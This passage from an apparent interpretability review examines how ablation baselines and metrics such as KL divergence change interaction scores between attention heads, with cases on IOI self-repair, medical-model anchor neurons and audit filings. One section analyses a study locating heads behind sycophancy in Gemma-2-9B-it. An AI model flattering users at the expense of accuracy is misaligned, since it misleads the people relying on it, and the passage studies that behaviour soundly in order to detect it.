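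The choice of corrupted prompt has a similar effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted IOI sentences in two ways, by swapping the two names and by using three different names so that none repeats. A swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so the outputs of the heads that detect repetition should change little. With swapped names, the interactions nearly disappeared, and a ranking of heads by ablation effect would have left all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of those heads ranked second when the sentence used three different names.

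More recent studies have reached conclusions that hold when the baseline changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five language models, then set each circuit's outputs to zero. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did, or 5.4 points more with a second extraction method. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani consider zero an arbitrary value for a model, so they repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

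That repeat makes it unlikely that the lack of specificity is a side effect of zero ablation. But the finding rests on comparisons between large drops in accuracy, which can hold despite shifts that would reverse the sign of a small pair difference. The repeat also does not show that the two methods are interchangeable. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal.

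Gong and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on interactions. They tried to identify the eight IOI backup heads under four types of ablation. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking of heads by | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
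| Growth of that effect once the name movers are gone | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The growth in the second row comes entirely from interactions with the name movers, and ranking the backups by it works well at every baseline. The table covers only the ranking, so the sizes of the individual interactions may still have varied across baselines.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components make up for part of the loss when an earlier one is ablated. The backup name movers are the best-known example. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews the other early findings. McGrath and colleagues observed compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B, which they called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before later layers read it, and part to a small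 number of neurons. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

Later components can also worsen the damage from an ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is present but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. If we treat the circuit and the remaining heads as two components, their pair difference is about +2.5.

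In July 2026, Gong and colleagues published conditional co-ablation, a method for finding the components responsible for self-repair. The analyst chooses a set of heads to remove, such as the three name movers, and measures the effect of ablating every other head both in the intact model and with the chosen set removed. The analyst then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. This is meant to catch backups that single-head ablation misses.

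This growth can be written exactly in terms of interactions. Removing one head changes another head's effect by their excess damage, which is the negative of their pair difference in the full model. Removing three changes the candidate's effect by the sum of all the pair, triple and four-way interactions, counted by removal, that link it to the removed heads. Gong and colleagues also tested a version that kept only the pair interactions. Its AUC was 0.927, compared with 0.941 for the full method, so pairs contain most of the information needed to find the backups. However, it needed twice as many model runs because it had to test each name mover separately.

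Several controls support the method. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed gave an AUC of 0.758, so the comparison with the intact model is important. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. Removing these sets instead gave an AUC of about 0.40, so general disruption does not expose the backups. When they prevented normalisation from rescaling the stream, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983.

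The ranking is a limited guide to which heads perform repair. Its top eight heads included only four of the eight documented backups. The score measures how much a head changes the whole output distribution, regardless of whether the change favours the correct name. Across 12 tests involving four kinds of heads, the ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

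### Letting later heads respond, or freezing them

Gong and colleagues measured repair directly by freezing the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. Ablating the name movers had lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, and freezing the documented backups as well lowered it by another 0.57, to 1.72. Ablating the name movers therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.28 if the backups can respond and by 0.85 if they cannot.

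These measurements also split the pair difference of −0.72 between the two groups, which left the backups free to respond. If "intact" instead means that the backups keep their original outputs, the four values are 2.57 with both groups, 2.27 with only the name movers, 1.72 with only the frozen backups, and 1.27 with neither. The pair difference is then

2.57 − 2.27 − 1.72 + 1.27 = −0.15.

About four fifths of the interaction comes from the backups changing their outputs. The rest comes from their original outputs having more effect once the name movers are gone. Both scores use the same heads, prompts and zero baseline. The −0.72 score describes what happens when the name movers are removed, while the −0.15 score describes how the rest of the model combines the two groups' outputs.

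### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that apparent repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted and had opposite answers. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half the total effect on the answer.

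Instead of deleting the core, they adjusted its activation in steps and called the setting the dose, λ. The dose is +1 when the core has its normal value, −1 when it has its value on the partner prompt, and 0 at the midpoint m. Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / (partner value − normal value).

Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that m = 3. Zero ablation of this neuron has opposite effects on the two prompts. On the true statement, it gives a dose of 2 × 3/(1 − 5) = −1.5, which pushes the model past the opposite answer. On the false statement, it gives a dose of 2 × 3/(5 − 1) = +1.5, which makes the neuron's signal stronger than normal.

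Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for individual pairs. The formula divides by the difference between the two normal values, so the dose can be very large when that difference is small. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which other prompt is used.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component contributed to the answer at each dose. For doses between −1 and +1, most contributions followed a straight line:

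contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it contributes less when the core's signal is stronger. Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. That proportion may not be typical, because the researchers considered only components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

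Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. The size of γ also correlated with how closely the component's weights matched the direction in which the core writes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This is good evidence that the slope reflects the model's wiring and not just the experiment. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

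The law holds only over a limited range, because responses level off beyond a dose of −1. A zero ablation with a dose of −1.5 is outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues successfully tested the law. Apart from the IOI heads, all the evidence comes from one true-or-false task.

### What a negative score can mean

Three mechanisms can produce the same negative pair difference. Suppose an earlier head adds 4 to the logit difference, and a later head responds to it in one of these ways.

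| Later head | Its contribution with the earlier head at full, half and zero strength | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −1, −0.5, 0 | −1 |
| Gradual backup | 0, 0.5, 1 | −1 |
| Backup with a threshold | 0, 0, 1 | −1 |

The pair difference is the later head's contribution with the earlier head intact, minus its contribution with the earlier head absent. In all three cases, removing the earlier head causes a loss of 3 instead of 4, so 1 appears to have been repaired. In the counterweight case, however, nothing replaces the earlier head's contribution, and removing that head only ends the suppression.

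The counterweight in the table works without any nonlinearity. This later head reads the earlier head's signal and writes back −1/4 of it, and the output is the sum of the two. If the analyst freezes the later head, the pair difference is 0.

Two further measurements can tell these cases apart. Testing at half strength reveals the threshold, and ablating the later head in the intact model shows whether it was already working against the output. Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines, which is evidence against thresholds in the components they studied. This result does not distinguish a counterweight from a gradual backup, because both follow straight lines with the same slope. Under the law, a gradual backup is a counterweight whose opposition to the earlier head exactly cancels a contribution of its own. In these gradual cases, "recruiting a backup" and "releasing an opposition" therefore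 partly describe the same response.

More than one of these patterns occurs among the IOI heads. The effects below, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, show how much each head raises the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers.

| Head | Documented role | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated | Pair difference with the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 | −1.52 |
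| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.60 |
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.26 |

Heads 10.7 and 11.2 work against the correct answer in the intact model, which fits a standing opposition well. Head 10.2 helps slightly at first and more later, as a backup would. Together, the eight documented backups also help in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that their responses grew with each name mover removed, which fits a gradual response better than a single switch. On the available evidence, the October argument describes very well how some of these heads respond, but "opposition" is a misleading word for a group that normally supports the correct answer.

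Whether a score follows a straight-line law or has a threshold affects how far it will carry over to another baseline. If the straight-line law holds, moving the core from its normal value to dose λ gives a pair difference of γ(1 − λ). The model determines γ, just as it determined β in the product formula, and the ablation determines 1 − λ. Two studies could then report scores of −0.5 and −1 for the same pair only because one used a dose twice as far from normal. With a threshold, mild ablation might show no interaction, and stronger ablation would suddenly reveal one.

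### Whether any baseline is privileged

Some researchers prefer baselines that keep activations realistic, a concern that also led Hooker to generalize functional ANOVA. Miller and colleagues consider mean and resample ablation more principled than zero ablation for this reason. But the mean activation may also be unrealistic, since there may be no prompt that produces it. Resampling uses a real activation but places it among components responding to a different prompt. Li and Janson argue that almost any change to one internal component creates a combination that never occurs naturally, because the components' values are so closely related. Realism is a matter of degree, but it can help an analyst choose between baselines.

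Li and Janson base their own proposal on loss. They say ablation harms a model in two ways: deletion, which removes needed information, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on one component to choose between two labels. With the information deleted, the model should ideally give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the analyst instead inserts the component's value from an example with the other label, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and its loss is infinite.

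Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, measured against the intact model's predictions. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better, because a random replacement's loss is an average of the losses for particular constants and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. On IOI, for the median head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resample ablation. By this measure, most of the damage in standard ablation experiments comes from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

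Replacing an absent component's output with the constant that minimizes error is the strongest case for a privileged baseline, but it works better for single components than for interactions, because the best constant for one component can depend on which others are absent. Suppose a model's output is xi·xj, where xi and xj are the outputs of components i and j. They are either both +1 or both −1, equally often, so the model's output is always 1. If only j is ablated, its best constant is 0, which makes the model's output 0 and the squared error 1. The same is true if only i is ablated. If both are ablated, setting both constants to 1 gives the correct output every time.

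If v is minus the error, choosing new constants for each set gives a pair difference of 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while keeping the constants that were best for each part alone gives 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Optimal ablation therefore needs another rule to define a unique pair score. Choosing new constants for each set also leaves the four measurements without a shared baseline, so the score is no longer a pair term of the baseline version of functional ANOVA.

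Li and Janson found the same dependence in circuit discovery, where finding the best constants separately for every candidate circuit would take too much computation. They also acknowledge that the method may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, and that for some components every constant is misleading. Training a model with random components switched off would teach it to treat zero as a neutral value. They object that this would produce a different model, probably with more redundancy, which is one of the things an interaction score is supposed to measure.

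The purpose of the analysis sometimes determines which definition of absence to use. An engineer who plans to delete two heads without replacing them needs zero ablation, because the smaller model will have zeros in place of their outputs. If the engineer can add constants to compensate, as some pruning methods do, optimal ablation is the better test, with the constants for both heads chosen together. A researcher asking why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in a particular sentence would do better with a counterfactual prompt that changes only the names. In each case, the later heads should be free to respond to the change, as they would in the situation being studied. Freezing them makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how the last layers combine their inputs.

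Miller and colleagues draw a general conclusion from such cases: "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Each baseline defines a different estimand (the quantity being estimated), so scores of 6 and −2 for the same pair are both correct. No single baseline is therefore right for every purpose, but some may still be better than others for a given purpose. If the question is what a head's information contributes to IOI, the results of Li and Janson are strong evidence against using resample ablation, because for a typical component more than 80% of the damage it measures comes from the misleading replacement.

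## When decompositions disagree about safety-relevant behaviour

Two analysts can report different scores for the same pair of heads and both be right. Which score a reader believes matters little for a task like IOI, but it matters more for safety-relevant behaviour because someone may act on the result.

Suppose an evaluator removes attention heads one at a time to find which ones make a model flatter its users. This test will miss two heads that back each other up, but it will find two heads that work only as a pair. Whether the heads are labelled redundant or cooperative therefore affects which tests the evaluator can trust. The ranking of pairs also matters, because the evaluator is likely to blame the pair with the largest score. And if a company describes its model's workings to a regulator, a second analyst studying the same model should reach a compatible description.

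### Head pairs in a study of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied it in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. They used 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading quarterly results. The model responded to each situation as different characters, described in the system prompt. One character agrees out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict, and a fourth is neutral.

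To find the heads involved, they zero-ablated each of the 96 heads in six layers and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For 26 heads, ablation disrupted the warm character more than 1.5 times as much as the other two agreeable characters. No head was selective for either of those two.

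Jain and colleagues then ablated pairs of heads and divided the joint KL by the sum of the two single-head KLs. They called a pair synergistic if this ratio was above 1 and redundant if it was below 1. The last column gives the label the adding convention would assign, using minus the KL as the value function.

| Heads | Joint KL | Sum of single KLs | Ratio | Published label | Label when adding heads |
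|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | Synergistic | Redundant |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 | Synergistic | Redundant |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 | Synergistic | Redundant |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | Redundant | Synergistic |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 | Redundant | Synergistic |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 | Redundant | Synergistic |

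They conclude that heads 22.9, 22.3 and 26.6 form a cooperative circuit, and that 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 are backups that can substitute for one another. The numbers do not support the second conclusion, because backups, like an OR pair, should have a ratio above 1. In the pairs labeled redundant, the ratio is below 1/2, so the joint KL is smaller than the average of the two single-head KLs. For example, ablating head 22.11 alone gives a KL of 0.011, but ablating 22.10 as well lowers it to 0.004, which brings the model closer to its normal output. Removing a backup should move the model further from that output.

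### How KL divergence creates interactions

A simpler explanation is that the heads' effects on the logits add up and the choice of KL creates the apparent interactions. Let p be the intact model's next-token probabilities, and let δ be the change that an ablation makes to each token's logit. The ablated model then gives each token a probability proportional to p × e^δ, and the KL from the intact to the ablated distribution is

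KL = log(average of e^δ) − average of δ ≈ ½ Var(δ),

where the averages and the variance weight each token by p. The approximation holds for small changes, and the KL in the opposite direction has the same leading term. Shifting every logit by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities, which is why only the variance of δ matters.

Now suppose that two heads cause changes δ1 and δ2, and that ablating both causes exactly δ1 + δ2. The heads do not interact in logits. But the variance of a sum includes a covariance term, so

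joint KL ≈ KL1 + KL2 + Cov(δ1, δ2).

Two heads that push the logits the same way therefore look superadditive, and two heads that push in opposite directions look subadditive. If ρ is the correlation between the two changes, then

ratio ≈ 1 + 2ρ√(KL1 × KL2) / (KL1 + KL2).

Even when two heads have additive effects on the logits and equal single-head KLs, the KL from ablating both can be anywhere from 0 to 2 times the sum of the single-head KLs. For example, suppose only two next tokens are possible, they are equally likely, and each head adds 0.2 to the logit difference between them. Ablating either head gives a KL of 0.005. Ablating both shifts the logit difference by 0.4 and gives a KL of 0.020, which is twice the sum. If the heads instead push in opposite directions, ablating both changes nothing, so the KL is 0.

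All six of Jain and colleagues' ratios fall within this range, but the range is narrower for heads with unequal KLs, so each pair needs its own check. The sums in the table imply single-head KLs of about 0.0095 for head 22.9, 0.0085 for 22.3, 0.0025 for 26.6 and 0.0065 for 18.5. With these values and the single-head KLs Jain and colleagues report for 22.10 and 22.11, additive logits can account for every pair. The required correlations are about 0.4 to 0.8 for the pairs labeled synergistic and −0.8 to −0.9 for those labeled redundant. These correlations are also compatible with each other. Heads 22.9 and 22.3 would push the logits in similar directions, while 18.5 would push against both.

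The approximation should be good at this scale, because the largest joint KL, 0.032, corresponds to logit changes with a standard deviation of only about 0.25. Small effects are also common in single-head ablations. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), the largest KL from ablating any one of 60 heads in GPT-2 small was 0.005.

The published ratios cannot distinguish additive sycophancy heads from interacting ones. A ratio well above 2 would have been evidence of a real interaction, and heads that truly back each other up could produce one because their single-head KLs are close to zero.

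Jain and colleagues could distinguish the two explanations with a few further measurements:

- They could compare the joint change in the logits with the sum of the two separate changes, token by token. Any difference is a real interaction in logits.
- They could measure the effect of the second head starting from the model in which the first is already missing. If logits add, the KL of that step should be about the same as when the first head is intact. In the two-token example, both are about 0.005.
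- They could ablate heads 22.9, 22.3 and 26.6 together. A variance contains no three-way terms, so additive logits predict a KL of about 0.045 from the single and pair results. A very different value would count against additivity.

The same problem affects their tests of larger groups. Ablating the six heads they rated most important gave a joint KL of 17% to 24% of the sum of the single-head KLs, which they interpret as the heads compensating for one another. Ablating ten heads gave 96% of the sum for the warm character, 148% for the approval-seeking one and 127% for the conflict-avoidant one. Even if the heads' effects on the logits simply add, the ratio of joint KL to the sum for ten heads can be anywhere from 0 to 10. For the warm character, adding four more heads to the first six roughly doubled the sum but raised the joint KL from 0.006 to 0.070. That could happen if the logit changes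 from the first six heads mostly cancel out.

KL is still useful because, as *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) explains, it works for open-ended prompts with no clearly correct answer. But KL doesn't measure the direction of a change. Ablating a head can make a reply more sycophantic, less sycophantic or just differently worded, and the KL may be the same in all three cases. A large joint KL therefore doesn't show that a pair of heads produces sycophancy. A signed measure would provide more direct evidence and would not create interactions between additive heads. One example is the logit of a word that begins an agreeing reply minus the logit of one that begins a disagreeing reply.

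The practical stakes are modest here, because ablating all ten heads had at most 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer's output. Jain and colleagues describe the computation as widely distributed, but someone who looked only at the labels might expect a small circuit with its own backups.

### Heads and MLP neurons in a medical model

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* avoids the KL problem by using logits. It looked for MLP neurons that medical language models depend on to answer exam questions. It defined the margin as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong one. To test a neuron, the researchers gave all its output weights the same magnitude but kept their signs. They called the neuron an anchor if this lowered the margin much more than doing the same to random neurons.

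AlphaMed-8B, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, had 64 anchors among about 459,000 neurons. Replacing the anchors' activations with their averages lowered its accuracy on MedQA exam questions from 71.3% to 42.9%, the largest drop among the six medical models. Accuracy on two other medical question sets barely changed.

In an exploratory test, the researchers ablated attention heads and anchors separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B, the effect was 5.557 for the heads, 2.071 for the anchors and 5.822 for both together. The separate effects sum to 7.628, so the excess damage is −1.806. In the other five models, the excess ranged from −0.360 to +0.248.

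The pair difference for AlphaMed-8B is +1.806 in the intact model. The paper calls this result redundancy, but it would count as synergy under the adding convention.

Measurements of AlphaMed-8B suggest that its anchors depend heavily on its heads. The anchors contribute 2.071 with the heads intact but only 0.265 with the heads ablated, a drop of about 87%. The heads depend less on the anchors, keeping about two thirds of their effect when the anchors are gone. This is what one would expect if the anchors mainly process information that the heads supply. Calling this relationship "redundancy" could therefore mislead, because engineers often use the word to mean spare capacity, which would let either component take over if the other were lost.

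A floor effect could produce the same pattern if ablating the heads left almost no margin to lose. The paper's other results imply a margin of about 28 for the intact AlphaMed-8B, so a floor seems unlikely if the joint test used the same measure and similar questions. The researchers also measured the margin against the same wrong answer throughout each ablation, because switching to a new strongest wrong answer could make additive components appear to interact.

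The evidence is thin in other ways. Each model has a single measurement, with no variance estimate or replication. The appendix that reports the test does not identify the heads or give the number of questions. The researchers interpret only the AlphaMed-8B result, not the smaller interactions.

Which model has the largest interaction also depends on whether scores are raw or relative. AlphaMed-8B has the largest raw interaction, but AFM-OpenMed has the largest relative one. AFM-OpenMed's interaction is only +0.122, but that is 68% of its small expected joint effect (0.180). The researchers warn against comparing these ratios, and an auditor who ranked models by ratio alone would investigate the wrong one.

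Other fields use the same labels. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer that classifies particle jets from collisions. Ablating two of its heads together lowered the average logit difference by 0.732, compared with 2.244 for the sum of their separate effects, and the paper calls the heads redundant. But the separate effects average 1.122, so for at least one head, ablating it alone does more damage than ablating both. Two heads with spare capacity would not behave this way. These heads more likely offset each other in part, so that removing one leaves the other's effect unopposed.

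### Whether two auditors would file the same claim

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on matters such as "the general logic of the AI system". According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The provisions Mahale quotes do not mention circuits, but circuit analysis is an obvious candidate for evidence about how a model works. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they used the same model and software but chose different defensible settings.

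The test used the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and took every setting from published software. The full design had 18,480 combinations of seven choices. One circuit-search method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required score. The other 7,561 produced a usable claim.

A fixed program, rather than a language model, then turned each circuit into a short statement. The main version of the statement gives the part of the model that contains most of the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and how spread out the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two analyses drawn at random from the 7,561 have different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounts for 41.1% of the analyses, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", for 28.5%.

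Making everyone use the same setting for one choice helps only a little.

| Choice | Options | Disagreement once everyone uses the same option |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search method | 7, of which 6 ran | 70.2% |
| Score required of a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

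The metric affects the statement more than any other factor, but it explains only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts explains 78.8%. A standards body that looked only at circuits would therefore standardise the ablation method, which would barely reduce the disagreement between filings.

Two of the four metrics resemble the contrast between adding and removing heads. Sufficiency measures how well a circuit works alone, while comprehensiveness measures the damage from removing it. Almost every analysis that used comprehensiveness produced a usable circuit, but 78% of those that used sufficiency did not. These two kinds of test can give different results even for the same circuit. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* compared how much of the output returned when a circuit was restored to a corrupted run with how much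 was lost when it was ablated. In five test cases on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two amounts differed by 0.224 to 0.852.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether to file such a claim. The analyst runs the analysis under every defensible setting and finds the share of analyses that support the most common statement. With a tolerance of 20%, that share must be at least 80%, but the observed share is 41.1%. Even the coarsest statement for a person affected by a decision, which has only two possible versions, reaches 72.9%.

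### How much of the disagreement is real

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, so some of the statements differ only because one analyst's rule allowed a bigger circuit. Mahale removed size from the statement, leaving only whether the circuit is mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. Disagreement fell to 27.1%.

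That average combines very different cases. When the statement includes the circuit's spread, the figure is similar, at 27.5%, and Mahale breaks it down by circuit size. Circuits with 10 edges disagree 45% of the time, while circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges never disagree. The agreement at these two largest sizes means little, because random circuits that large also all produce the same statement. Across the other sizes, same-size pairs disagree about 45% of the time.

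Circuit size also distorts the comparison with chance. With size held fixed, circuits found by search disagree 27.1% of the time and random ones 38.2%. Across all sizes, the order reverses, with searched circuits disagreeing 73.2% of the time and random circuits of matching sizes 67.7%. A random circuit of 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP layer, so its statement is always the same, which lowers the overall rate for random circuits. Mahale concludes that the search does find information about the model, though not enough to make the filings consistent.

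The experiment probably overstates how often careful auditors would disagree. The smallest circuits, those with 10 edges, make up a third of the usable analyses, yet they completed the sentence correctly only about 51% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing between the two names. Mahale treats the settings that produced them as defensible because published software offers them, but a competent auditor would also check accuracy before filing and reject most of these circuits.

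The statements are also less contradictory than they appear. Mahale treats "early layers" and "late layers" as contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. In the IOI circuit, however, early heads detect the repeated name and late heads write the answer, so each statement describes part of the mechanism. They conflict because each filing has to name a single dominant region. Allowing filings to name both regions might have produced much more agreement, but it would also have given the regulator less information.

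Neither objection removes the problem entirely. If accuracy had already risen by the time circuits reached 2,000 edges, disagreement among accurate circuits of that size was still 57%. A regulator who received one of the two common statements could not tell from it that an equally standard analysis supports the other.

### From circuits to pair scores

Mahale tested circuits, not interaction scores, on one model and one task, so the 73.2% figure does not estimate how often two analysts would disagree about a pair of heads. A replication on Pythia-160m, a small model with a different architecture, was planned but had not been run by August 2026.

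Some of the sources of disagreement would also affect pair scores, because scoring a pair requires choosing an ablation method, corrupted prompts, an output measure and a set of test prompts. The search method and the score required of a circuit matter only if analysts first extract a circuit and then score the pairs inside it. Two analysts who do this may not examine the same pairs, since two of Mahale's circuits typically shared only 4% of their edges. They can avoid this by naming the pairs in advance.

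The filing rule could easily be adapted so that the statement is whether a pair's score is positive, negative or zero, and the settings include the interaction index. In the earlier three-head game where D(p) = −1 + 2p, two of the seven indices give a negative score, three give zero and two give a positive score. The most common result covers 43% of the indices, and two different indices chosen at random disagree 76% of the time, so no statement about the sign would be fit to file. A claim that the IOI induction heads and S-inhibition heads are synergistic would be much more stable across indices, since every common index gives these pairs a positive score or one very close to zero. The claim would still have to hold for other baselines and output measures.

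Under this rule, the share depends on which settings the filer lists, so a filer can raise it by adding several near-copies of a favourable setting. This weakness matters more in an audit than in research. Mahale requires a published source for every setting, but the literature contains many near-copies. The measured disagreement also isn't necessarily a lower bound. Mahale calls it one because the software lacked some defensible methods, such as optimal ablation, but adding a method that usually supports the most common statement would lower the disagreement.

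Agreement also cannot reveal an error that all the analysts share. If every listed setting used KL to measure the effects of the sycophancy heads, the analysts might all call heads 22.9 and 22.3 synergistic, and the claim would pass at any tolerance, even if the two heads' effects on the logits are additive.
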